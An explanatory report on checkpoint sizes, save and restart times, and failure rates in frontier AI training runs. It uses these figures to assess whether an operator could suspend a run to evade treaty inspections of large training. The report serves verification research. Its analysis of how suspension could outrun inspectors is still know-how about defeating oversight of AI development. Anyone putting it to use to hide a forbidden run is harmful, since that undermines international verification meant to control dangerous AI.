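# How fast a frontier AI training run can be checkpointed, suspended and resumed

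## What a training run is and what it means to suspend one

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of text and other data into an AI model. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts the data well. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on forecasting the speed of such runs, reports that training a large model usually takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation).

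The operator of a run that long can save its progress to storage, stop the chips, and later continue from the same point. Engineers do this all the time for practical reasons. Drawing on arms control, several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit large training runs and send inspectors into data centers to check. If an operator can stop a run before the inspectors arrive, they may find thousands of idle chips. Whether this is realistic depends on how long a few technical and diplomatic steps take.

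### One step of training

Training proceeds in steps. Each step processes one batch of data and ends with one update of the weights. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides the step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from the batch, and comparing them with the actual data gives a measure of error. The backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, a number that shows how fast and in which direction the error would change if that weight increased slightly. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights.

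According to the same guide, recent training runs use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a model with 405 billion weights, reports 15.6 trillion tokens of data and batches of 16 million tokens in its largest configurations. If every batch had been that size, the run would have taken just under a million steps.

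The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Write *g* for the gradient of a weight *w* in the current step, and *m* and *v* for the two averages. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run, the update is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below 1, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The change to a weight therefore depends on gradients from many earlier steps as well as the current one. The stored averages are the optimizer state, and they usually take up more space than the weights. A developer who saved only the weights could keep training the model but could not resume the same run.

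Other data in chip memory is kept only briefly. During the forward pass, the chips store intermediate results (activations), which they need for the backward pass and discard as the gradients build up. After the update, they can discard the gradients too. The end of a step is therefore a convenient time to save, because that is when there is the least data to copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of about 20 seconds for a normal step on a Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a cycle of about one second in a simulation. In either case, an operator who lets the current step finish before stopping waits only seconds.

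### Why one failed chip stops the others

No single chip can hold a frontier model in training. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* calculates that the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with only 7 billion weights take up 112 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100, the chip that Meta used for Llama 3, has 80. Engineers therefore divide the work, and *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the main ways of doing it:

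- In data parallelism every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. A "fully sharded" variant saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each chip, which fetches the other slices when it needs them.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the individual layers of the model, so that several chips compute one layer together.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips, and the data passes from one to the next.

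Large runs combine these methods. For most of its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text), Llama 3 used groups of 128 chips. Each group divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the work of each stage. At full size, 128 groups, or 16,384 chips, ran at the same time on different parts of the batch. The state of the run was split across all of these chips.

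The chips depend on each other because they exchange gradients. Every group must begin the next step with the same weights, and the update needs the combined gradients of all groups, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip. This is called synchronous training. If a chip fails, the exchange cannot finish and the other chips sit idle. The operator usually cannot drop the failed chip and continue, because standard communication software needs a complete list of participants when it starts up, as Salpekar and colleagues explain. Instead, the operator ordinarily stops the whole job, replaces the faulty machine and restarts every chip from the last saved copy.

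Meta has since loosened this arrangement. In the newer system, the cluster holds 10 to 20 replicas of the model, each on thousands of chips, and when a chip fails, only its own replica goes offline. When that replica returns, it copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, after which all replicas match again. This helps the run recover from accidents, but an operator who wants to stop the entire run still has to halt every replica.

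### The training state and the checkpoint

The training state is everything an operator needs to continue a run exactly where it stopped: the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data, the step count and the random seeds. The last three are tiny but necessary. Without the position in the data, the resumed run would repeat some batches or skip others, and Meta's engineers follow a rule that the run trains on each batch exactly once. The step count matters because the learning rate commonly follows a schedule tied to it. The seeds fix random choices such as the order of the data.

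In normal operation, a resumed run does not exactly match an uninterrupted one, because the same calculation on a GPU can give results that differ in the last digits from one execution to the next. Any two executions of the same run differ by this kind of rounding error, even if neither is interrupted. Meta's team obtained identical checkpoints in tests on single machines, but only by switching off some of the software's speed optimizations, which they did to find faulty hardware.

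A checkpoint is a copy of the training state kept outside the memory of the chips that do the training. It may be stored on disks or, temporarily, in the ordinary memory of nearby machines. ("Gradient checkpointing" is an unrelated technique for reducing memory use within a training step.) *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, describes the simplest method, in which training pauses until the whole copy has reached reliable storage. In asynchronous checkpointing, the system instead copies the state quickly to nearby memory, then writes it to storage while training continues. The blocking time is the part of a save during which training is paused. Engineers have worked hard to shorten it because long runs save checkpoints routinely, even when each one is many terabytes.

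Developers adopted checkpointing because hardware fails, with no thought of inspectors. If a chip fails during a run that has no checkpoint, all the training progress is lost, and *MoFa* calls saving and resuming the fundamental mechanism for getting through such interruptions. The technique is also older than the present generation of AI. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another paper on checkpointing, cites a Berkeley Lab tool for Linux clusters and a 2009 tool for programs on Nvidia GPUs. Proposals for inspecting AI data centers came well over a decade after the 2009 tool.

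Saving checkpoints more often takes more time and storage bandwidth but reduces the work lost in a crash. Meta's newer system saves the weights and optimizer state every 100 steps, or about every half hour at 20 seconds a step. Storage therefore almost always holds a copy of the run that is less than an hour old.

### Suspension as ordinary practice

A suspension is a deliberate stop after a checkpoint, with the intention of resuming. It differs from a crash mainly in how much work is lost. A crash destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, whereas an operator who chooses when to stop can save first and lose almost nothing.

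Deliberate stops are common. Over 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 47, nearly one a day, were planned for firmware upgrades, configuration changes or dataset updates. Some operators also stop training because they want the chips for something else. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes WeChat-YATT, a training system that attempts an extra checkpoint when online services need its chips back. It can later resume on a cluster with a different number of GPUs, so a run is not bound to the machines on which it started.

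An inspector can conclude little from a record showing that a run stopped on a given afternoon, because large runs stop often.

### Why an agreement might limit training runs

No treaty currently limits AI training. Proponents of one cite the risks they see in very capable systems, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that even rival states might cooperate against dangers of this size, but that a state will hesitate to restrain itself if it cannot verify that others are doing the same.

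Training is attractive to regulate because it is large and physical. Nobody has a good test for whether a project is dangerous, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses large training runs as a rough proxy that an outsider could in principle check. The most specific proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superhuman AI. The draft agreement would ban any run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training) and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Meta's Llama 3 run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 38 times the proposed ceiling.

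The proxy has known weaknesses. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve. Scher and Thiergart add that agreements may one day have to cover later stages of training or the use of finished models, as well as pretraining. These are objections to where the line should go, and wherever it goes, the practical problem is still how to tell whether a building full of chips is training a model or doing something else.

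*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection the most straightforward verification method and the one with the strongest precedent in existing treaties, but says that inspections need a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors in a data center might examine, including chip identifiers, logs of chip activity, records of training runs and signs of tampering. It also suggests challenge inspections, which a party could demand on short notice when it suspects a violation. It names hidden hardware and doctored logs as ways to defeat a data center inspection. Suspension differs from both because the chips are all where the operator declared them to be but are not training anything when the inspectors arrive.

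### The intervals that decide the matter

Five intervals determine whether a suspension could outrun an inspection, and at what price.

| Interval | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Time to save | Operator orders a checkpoint | A complete copy exists outside the training chips |
| Time to stop | Operator orders the run to stop | No chip is working on the run |
| Idle time | The last chip stops | Operator orders the run to resume |
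| Restart time | Operator orders the run to resume | The first new step is complete |
| Access delay | Inspectors give first notice | Inspectors reach the equipment or records they want to examine |

The time to save and the time to stop overlap, because an operator who wants to lose no progress has to save before stopping. An operator who accepts a small loss can stop sooner and rely on the latest routine checkpoint. The access delay is longer than the notice period, which is the minimum warning a treaty requires inspectors to give, because inspectors must also complete the formalities at the site and reach the right room. Notice periods in existing treaties range from hours to days.

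An inspection meant to catch a run in progress fails if the operator can stop the run in less time than inspectors need to get access. Wasil and colleagues call for verification that gives "early and reliable warning signs", and an inspection that can be evaded this way is not reliable in their sense, even if the notice period is short.

The other two intervals determine how much the operator loses by suspending the run until an inspection ends. Each suspension delays the run by roughly the blocking time of the final save plus the idle time and the restart time, and the operator still pays for the cluster while it sits idle. If these losses were large enough, frequent inspections would slow a forbidden run even if they never detected it. The comparison also doesn't apply to inspectors who stay on site. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips,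 which would make the access delay close to zero.

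## How large a checkpoint is and how long it takes to save

A checkpoint of a frontier model takes up several terabytes (trillions of bytes). Almost all of that is the weights and the numbers the optimizer keeps for each weight, so multiplying the number of weights by the bytes stored for each weight gives a good estimate of the size. The 2026 paper on *DataStates-LLM* lists 173 gigabytes of weights and optimizer data for a model with 13 billion weights, and about 80 megabytes of settings and bookkeeping.

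### Bytes per weight

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and using 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each) where rounding would do harm. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes the forward and backward passes as running mostly in 16 bits and the optimizer's update as running in 32.

The update needs the extra digits because one step changes a weight only slightly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a weight equals 1 and a step should raise it to 1.001, the result is rounded back to 1, and a thousand such steps would leave the weight where it started. The optimizer therefore applies its updates to a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and the chips make a 16-bit working copy from it for the next step.

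*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes the memory that this arrangement takes up:

| Item | Bytes per weight | Does a checkpoint need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working copy of the weights | 2 | Optional |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | No |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | Yes |
| Adam's average of recent gradients (32-bit) | 4 | Yes |
| Adam's average of their squares (32-bit) | 4 | Yes |
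| Total in memory | 16 | |

At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 gigabytes during training. A checkpoint can be smaller because the optimizer has already used the gradients by the end of a step, and leaving them out reduces the total to 14 bytes per weight. A developer can also leave out the 16-bit weights, since rounding the master copy reproduces them, which reduces the total to 12 bytes.

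Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, counts 12 bytes of checkpoint per model weight in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model, or at least 14 bytes per weight. Measurements in the 2026 *DataStates-LLM* paper fit the higher figure, with checkpoints about seven times the size of the 16-bit weights for all three models. Its software saved 5.8 gigabytes of 16-bit weights and 35 gigabytes of 32-bit data for a model with 3 billion weights, 13 and 82 gigabytes for one with 7 billion, and 25 and 148 gigabytes for one with 13 billion.

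### Three model sizes

| Weights in the model | 16-bit weights alone | Checkpoint at 12 bytes | Checkpoint at 14 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.14 TB | 0.84 TB | 0.98 TB |
| 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 4.86 TB | 5.67 TB |
| 2 trillion | 4 TB | 24 TB | 28 TB |

The middle row is the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Models as large as the one in the last row also exist. Salpekar and colleagues mention a hardware fault at Meta that they traced to 32 weights out of 2 trillion. The first row's 0.98 terabytes, spread over 80 chips, comes to about 12 gigabytes per chip. This is consistent with the 2024 *DataStates-LLM* paper, which reports 10 to 15 gigabytes per chip across the models tested, including a 70-billion-weight model trained on 80 chips.

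A developer who keeps only the 16-bit weights needs a sixth or a seventh of the space a full checkpoint takes. But Sun and colleagues warn that resuming training from the weights alone, without the optimizer's averages, can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*, where *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square. In the middle of a run, *m* averages many gradients that partly cancel each other, so it is usually much smaller than √*v*, and the weight moves by a small fraction of the learning rate. On the first step after a restart with empty averages, Adam's correction for early steps makes *m* equal to the current gradient and √*v* equal to its absolute value. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, in a direction set by a single batch of data. The averages fill up again over the following steps,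 and a developer can limit the disruption by restarting with a very low learning rate. However, the extra digits of the master copy can't be recovered, and neither can the exact course the run would otherwise have taken.

### Lower precision and mixture-of-experts models

Storing the optimizer's numbers in fewer bits makes checkpoints smaller. *M+Adam* (2026) compares several combinations, including a 32-bit master copy with 16-bit averages, which takes 8 bytes per weight. Keeping everything in 16 bits takes 6 bytes but requires stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random to preserve small changes on average. According to *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025), 8-bit versions of Adam's two averages take 2 bytes in total, so using them with a 32-bit master copy also takes 6 bytes per weight. At that size, a checkpoint is 2.4 terabytes for the 405-billion-weight model and 12 terabytes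 for the 2-trillion-weight model, half the standard size.

Another approach leaves training unchanged and compresses only the saved file. The method in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (2026) shrank the stored averages by 67 to 72 percent and whole checkpoints by 47 to 52 percent. Its test models were an image classifier and a language model with 125 million weights. Llama 3 405B has more than 3,000 times as many weights, so checkpoints of models that size may not shrink by the same percentage.

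Sun and colleagues instead save only some of the model's layers each time. In one test they saved the odd layers in one checkpoint and the even layers in the next, which halved the storage, and then merged two such files to resume training. A 7-billion-weight model resumed this way ended with the same training error as the uninterrupted run and scored 72.9 on a general-knowledge test, compared with 73.1 for the uninterrupted run. But the merged file mixes layers from two different moments, so it is not a state the run was ever in. The tests covered only further tuning of small, already trained models on eight chips.

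Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, have large checkpoints relative to the computation they use. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The computation per token depends on the weights that token passes through, but the checkpoint has to hold every expert along with its master copy and averages. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion weights in total, so at the standard 12 bytes per weight its checkpoint would be 8 terabytes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that dropping the 32-bit master copy can be decisive for these models, because weights and optimizer state make up so much of what they keep in memory. Two runs that use the same amount of computation can therefore have checkpoints of very different sizes, so a treaty limit in FLOP puts no firm limit on the size of the saved state.

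### The shortest possible save

Saving a checkpoint takes at least as long as its size divided by the storage system's write bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that a Llama 3 405B checkpoint is 4,860 gigabytes, counting three 4-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion weights. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so the save would take at least 2.43 seconds.

The next table shows the same calculation for other cases, at 12 bytes per weight. The slowest bandwidth is only illustrative. The others are the peak bandwidth of the storage at Polaris, the American research supercomputer used for the tests in both *DataStates-LLM* papers, Epoch AI's figure for Meta, and the bandwidth capacity that engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, report for their own storage.

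| Storage bandwidth | 70 billion weights | 405 billion weights | 2 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TB/s | 8 s | 49 s | 4 min |
| 0.65 TB/s (Polaris) | 1.3 s | 7.5 s | 37 s |
| 2 TB/s (Meta) | 0.4 s | 2.4 s | 12 s |
| 10 TB/s (ByteDance) | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 2.4 s |

Each chip must also send out its share of the data, which takes very little time because all the chips can send at once. On Polaris, each chip can send 25 gigabytes per second to its machine's main memory, so a 12-gigabyte share takes about half a second.

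### Ways of saving

The simplest method is the synchronous save, which pauses training until the save is finished. Each chip copies its data into the main memory of its machine, software converts the data into a file format, and the machine writes the file to shared storage. The 2026 *DataStates-LLM* paper timed these stages on one of eight chips training a 7-billion-weight model with DeepSpeed, a widely used training program that saves this way by default. Copying took 1.9 seconds, conversion 3.9 and writing 16.1, for a total of about 22 seconds. Much of that time was avoidable, since in a separate test the standard saving function wrote about 1 gigabyte per second on machines capable of about 10.

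In a sharded save, the chips write at the same time, each saving the piece of the training state it already holds. In data parallelism many chips hold identical pieces, and only one copy of each has to be saved. Older software left this work to the first group of chips, and the rest had to wait. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system used at ByteDance that assigns each piece to the chip with the least to write so far. *DataStates-LLM* (2024) reports that each chip had to write 10.4 gigabytes when one copy of a 13-billion-weight model was in training, but only 650 megabytes when 16 copies shared the optimizer state among them.

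Sharding produces many files. *ByteCheckpoint* writes at least three per chip, or about 27,000 for a run on 8,960 chips, and Wan and colleagues found that the storage system spent much of its time managing files. The operation that joined the parts of each large file handled only one file at a time. The engineers cut the longest delay per file from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds by running such operations in parallel and removing unnecessary checks.

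An asynchronous save pauses training only while the data is copied into main memory, and *DataStates-LLM* shortens even that pause. The weights and the optimizer state do not change during the forward and backward passes, which make up most of a step, so the system starts the next step at once and copies the data during those passes. It delays the next update only if the copy is still unfinished by then. The 2024 *DataStates-LLM* paper notes that if checkpoints arrive faster than storage can absorb them, main memory fills up and training still has to wait.

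The fastest method keeps copies of the training state in other machines' memory instead of in storage. Each chip sends its part of the state to several other machines. When a machine fails, a spare takes its place and reads the missing part from one of the surviving copies. Epoch AI estimates that on the Llama 3 cluster, sending four copies of 4 gigabytes each over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.32 seconds. Google DeepMind has described a similar scheme for training its Gemini models. Meta's newer system gets much the same benefit from its replicas. Salpekar and colleagues explain that a healthy chip writes its state into main memory and the recovering chip fetches it from there, usually in less time than one step.

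Copies in memory disappear when the machines lose power, so Epoch AI expects operators to keep saving checkpoints to storage for maintenance and to protect against fires and power cuts. An operator who wants to switch off a whole cluster, or hand its machines to other users, also needs a complete copy in storage.

### Measured times

Real saves take much longer than dividing the checkpoint's size by the bandwidth suggests. The next table shows results from two sources. Wan and colleagues tested their system against the saving tool in Megatron, Nvidia's training software. The other results are for the 7-billion-weight model in the 2026 *DataStates-LLM* paper. The last three rows are approximate because they add up stages measured on a single chip.

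| Saving system | Weights | Chips | Training pauses for | Save complete after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, earlier system | 175 billion | 4,096 | – | 200 s |
| Megatron's tool | 70 billion | 2,400 | 4.7 s | 29 s |
| *ByteCheckpoint* | 70 billion | 2,400 | 0.5 s | 21 s |
| Megatron's tool | 70 billion | 4,800 | 4.7 s | 76 s |
| *ByteCheckpoint* | 70 billion | 4,800 | 0.4 s | 25 s |
| *ByteCheckpoint* | 405 billion | 8,960 | 0.6 s | 51 s |
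| DeepSpeed's default | 7 billion | 8 | 22 s | 22 s |
| TorchSnapshot | 7 billion | 8 | 1.3 s | 13 s |
| *DataStates-LLM* | 7 billion | 8 | 0.02 s | 4.4 s |

The run closest to frontier scale was a ByteDance production run with 405 billion weights. Saving its checkpoint took 51 seconds, at roughly 95 gigabytes per second. At the storage system's full bandwidth of 10 terabytes per second, writing it would take half a second, about a hundredth as long. The save took longer because a single run does not have the whole storage system to itself, and because the 51 seconds also include converting the data, creating thousands of files and checking at the end that every chip has finished. A run's first save takes even longer because the software needs 62 seconds to plan which chip writes what, but later saves reuse the plan.

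Saving the run's position in the training data caused some of the worst delays. That position includes text that the data-loading software has read but not yet used. For one setup with about 1 gigabyte of this text, Wan and colleagues report that collecting it stopped training for about 8 seconds, until they had the software prepare it one step in advance. Saving the data position also explains why the complete save of the 70-billion-weight model took slightly longer on 4,800 chips than on 2,400. The time to save only the weights and optimizer state fell from 13 seconds to 9. Megatron's tool, which saved only those two, slowed from 29 seconds to 76 as the cluster doubled.

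The 2024 *DataStates-LLM* paper reports checkpointing up to 48 times faster than with DeepSpeed's default, in a test with 30 billion weights. It calculates speed by dividing the size of the checkpoint by the time training stood still, so the gain means that training paused for much less time. The files did not necessarily reach the disks 48 times sooner. The 2026 *DataStates-LLM* paper uses the same measure and reports a gain of 2 to 10 times over DeepSpeed and TorchSnapshot, in tests on 80 chips with models of up to 70 billion weights. The total training time is more telling, because it was 195 seconds for 50 steps of the 7-billion-weight model with DataStates-LLM saving every second step, against 208 seconds with TorchSnapshot saving every tenth.

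None of these tests covers a model with 2 trillion weights, so projections from the measured rates are rough. At the 95 gigabytes per second of ByteDance's largest run, saving 24 terabytes would take a little over 4 minutes. ByteDance's earlier system took 200 seconds to save a model with 175 billion weights, a rate of about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, saving 24 terabytes would take almost 40 minutes. Saving a very large run could therefore take anywhere from a few minutes with well-tuned software to more than half an hour with poorly tuned software.

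### The best interval between checkpoints

The best interval balances the time that saves cost against the work that failures destroy. Epoch AI derives it as follows, noting that J. W. Young published an equivalent formula in 1974. Let *c* be the time that training loses to each save, *t* the interval between saves, *g* the number of chips and λ the rate at which a single chip fails. Saving takes up a share *c*/*t* of the time. Failures occur at the rate *g*λ, and each one destroys *t*/2 of work on average, because it is equally likely to strike at any point in the interval. The share of time lost is therefore:

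L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

It is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(gλ))

At this interval the two losses are equal, and together they come to √(2cgλ).

Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3 405B. Meta counted 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one failure per chip every 50,000 hours and one every three hours for the cluster. With *c* at 2.43 seconds, the best interval is just under 4 minutes and the loss is 2.1 percent of the time. Both results are estimates based on published data about the cluster, and Meta may have saved at other intervals. The 2.1 percent excludes the time needed to restart after each failure, which adds to the loss but does not change the best interval because it is the same however often the run saves.

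The result depends heavily on *c*. If training stopped for the full 51 seconds that *ByteCheckpoint* needed for a model of this size, the best interval on Meta's cluster would rise to 18 minutes and the lost training time to almost 10 percent. With the measured blocking time of 0.59 seconds, the best interval falls below 2 minutes and the loss to 1 percent. Crashes during the background write add about half a percentage point, because they send the run back to the previous checkpoint. Sun and colleagues cite overheads of 12 percent of training time, and up to 43 percent in some cases, so Epoch AI's estimate describes a cluster with very good storage.

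At 100,000 chips, Meta saves much less often than this formula would suggest. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. If each save blocked training for 12 seconds, the shortest possible time for 2 trillion weights at 2 terabytes per second, the formula would give an interval of about 3 minutes. Meta actually saves every 100 steps, or 33 minutes. If failures struck at random and each one sent the run back to storage, the run would complete only about one in six of these intervals without a crash.

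Because replicas recover from one another, Meta needs the stored checkpoint only to restart the whole system, which happens much less often. Writing it also takes little effort, since only one replica has to save the weights and optimizer state. The position in the data differs from chip to chip, so the system records it separately in a small file that it updates at every step.

Even at this slower pace, writing 24 terabytes every 33 minutes produces about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day. ByteDance keeps all its checkpoints so that engineers can trace problems later. It moves the older ones to slower disks, in a storage system that holds hundreds of petabytes.

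### Planned and unplanned stops

If a cluster like Meta's fails as a whole, the run goes back to the last complete checkpoint in storage. On average it loses half the interval between checkpoints, which is 50 steps or about 17 minutes. In the worst case it loses the full 33 minutes, plus the time the latest save had been running. With 100,000 chips, repeating 17 minutes of work takes about 28,000 chip-hours. For Llama 3 at Epoch AI's estimated interval of 4 minutes, the average loss would be 2 minutes on 16,384 chips, or about 500 chip-hours.

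In a planned stop, no training has to be redone, so the only loss is the time the chips spend waiting for the save. If they wait one minute, 100,000 chips lose about 1,700 chip-hours.

Asynchronous saving helps less when a run is being suspended than in normal operation, because there is no next training step to run while the files are being written. The suspension has to wait for the whole save, which took 51 seconds for ByteDance's largest run, rather than just the 0.6 seconds for which training normally pauses. The chips are free as soon as their data is in main memory, but the machines have to stay on until the last file reaches storage.

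An operator that saves checkpoints at Meta's interval would lose an average of 17 minutes of progress by skipping the final save, or about 0.02 percent of a 54-day run.

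## How long a suspended run takes to start again

Restarting a very large run takes longer than saving it. On about 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes to restart a run after a failure, despite a lot of engineering work to shorten the delay. A run suspended on purpose has to go through most of the same stages.

### The stages of a restart

The operator first needs a full set of working machines. In what Meta's engineers call a cold restart, the system stops the job, returns all its GPUs to the company's private cloud and requests a new allocation, which can take up to five minutes. In a warm restart, the system replaces only the failed machines, using a small reserve, which removes most of this delay.

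Each machine then starts the training software. According to *BootSeer* (2025), a paper on start-up delays in large training jobs, the machine usually downloads an image (a package of programs and settings) and then installs any software the image lacks. When many machines download the same image at once, they put a heavy load on the network and on the server that holds the image.

Next, the chips connect to each other. Each chip must get the network addresses of its partners and join several groups, such as the one with which it exchanges gradients. Most clusters use Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, for this. Meta's modified version took 17 seconds to open all the connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so a cluster about six times as large took about twelve times as long. Standard software can be much slower. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an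 earlier measurement of about 1,000 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs. The paper explains that PyTorch, a widely used training framework, exchanges addresses on a single thread and makes the chips wait for one another whenever it sets up a group, so the total work grows with the square of the number of chips.

The chips also have to load the checkpoint. At Meta, the total time to load it, start PyTorch and check the hardware did not grow much with cluster size. But *BootSeer* gives measurements from two industrial jobs and concludes that loading the checkpoint and the training data can take up most of the start-up time.

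Loading a checkpoint can involve much more data than saving it. Only one replica has to write the weights and optimizer state to storage, but every replica needs a copy before it can resume. For a model with 2 trillion weights, 12 copies total 288 terabytes. Storage that handles 2 terabytes per second takes 144 seconds to send all 12, compared with 12 seconds to write one. An operator could reduce the load on storage by having one replica read the checkpoint and pass it to the others.

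The first training step after a restart is also slow. A normal step on Meta's cluster takes about 20 seconds. The first can take several minutes, during which the system fetches upcoming batches, sets up the checkpointing software and compiles some of the programs that run on the GPUs. The length of this first step varied widely after cold restarts.

Meta's breakdown rests on very few tests, because experiments on 100,000 GPUs are too expensive to repeat. At their longest, allocation takes five minutes, connections take 200 seconds and the first step takes about 200 seconds. These add up to almost 12 minutes, before any time for loading, so a cold restart may take longer than the 10-minute total.

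### How often large runs fail

Restart time matters to developers because large runs fail often. Llama 3's training was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average, including planned interruptions. The next table compares its 419 unexpected failures with two later figures from Salpekar and colleagues, assuming 8 GPUs per server.

| Run | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures |
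|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta's figure for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job. GPU memory faults were the most common cause, at 23 percent. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which the run made new progress, was still 95 to 97 percent.

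At 100,000 GPUs the picture is much worse. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and the cluster then stands still for 10, only 8 minutes of each 18 remain for training:

effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

This result depends heavily on the failure rate, which Salpekar and colleagues call an estimate in one place and production data in another. The rate per server is almost three times that of their own 32,000-GPU job. If servers failed only as often as they did in that job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the same 10-minute restart would leave 80 percent of the time for training. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from Llama 3's record to a failure every 30 minutes for 96,000 GPUs, which would leave 67 percent.

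Meta's calculation also counts the 10-minute stall as part of the 18 minutes. If the cluster instead trained for 18 minutes after each restart before failing again, each cycle would last 28 minutes and the effective training time would be 64 percent. But the formula leaves out the steps that the run has to repeat after returning to its last checkpoint, and including them would lower the result.

### Restarting one replica at a time

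In Meta's replica system, a failed chip takes only its own copy of the model offline. Meta's engineers tested the system once at full scale, on 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings. They divided the cluster into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs, each training a copy of a model with several trillion weights, and then shut one replica down.

When one replica stopped responding, the others paused for about three minutes. The system waited 60 seconds before treating the replica as failed, then took a few seconds to regroup and about 20 to repeat the interrupted step. A software bug and a mechanism that prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's power consumption each added 45 seconds, which the engineers had not expected. Training then continued on 11 replicas. When the missing replica rejoined, it delayed the others by another 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

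The observed delays add up to about 4 minutes 40 seconds. The engineers have since fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power-related delay, and they expect the initial stall to fall to about a minute and a half. With the 100 seconds for rejoining, the total would be about three minutes, which is the figure they use to estimate effective training time. They assume that a full repair still takes 10 minutes, so the cluster stands still for 3 of them and trains with 11 of its 12 replicas for the other 7:

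effective training time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80 percent.) With the delays the engineers observed, the same calculation gives about 72 percent. Both figures are projections from a single shutdown, because the team did not run the system at this scale long enough to measure its effective training time directly.

While a replica is missing, each step processes less data, which could in principle harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested for this by training models with 3 billion active weights on 256 GPUs while repeatedly shutting down replicas. The training error fluctuated but returned to its normal course. They acknowledge that results at this scale may not carry over to the full cluster.

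After a complete suspension, no replica is still running to help the others restart. The design could still shorten one stage of a full restart, because NCCL has to connect only the 8,192 GPUs within each replica, and a separate protocol handles communication between replicas. Meta measured 17 seconds for about twice that many GPUs. The full-scale test began with 12 healthy replicas, so it doesn't show how long restarting all of them would take.

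### Other ways to lose less time

Other teams have tried to speed up recovery or to avoid full restarts altogether. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, a system that the company had used for more than a year. The evidence for these systems varies a great deal:

| System | Evidence | Scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's replicas | One full-scale test, then a calculation | 98,000 GPUs | Effective training time rises from 44% to 80% |
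| ByteRobust | Production runs | 9,600 GPUs | Effective training time of up to 97% |
| FFTrainer | Laboratory test | 128 GPUs | Recovery falls from 994 to 29 seconds |
| SPARe | Simulation | 600,000 GPUs | Training takes 40–50% less time than with ordinary replication |

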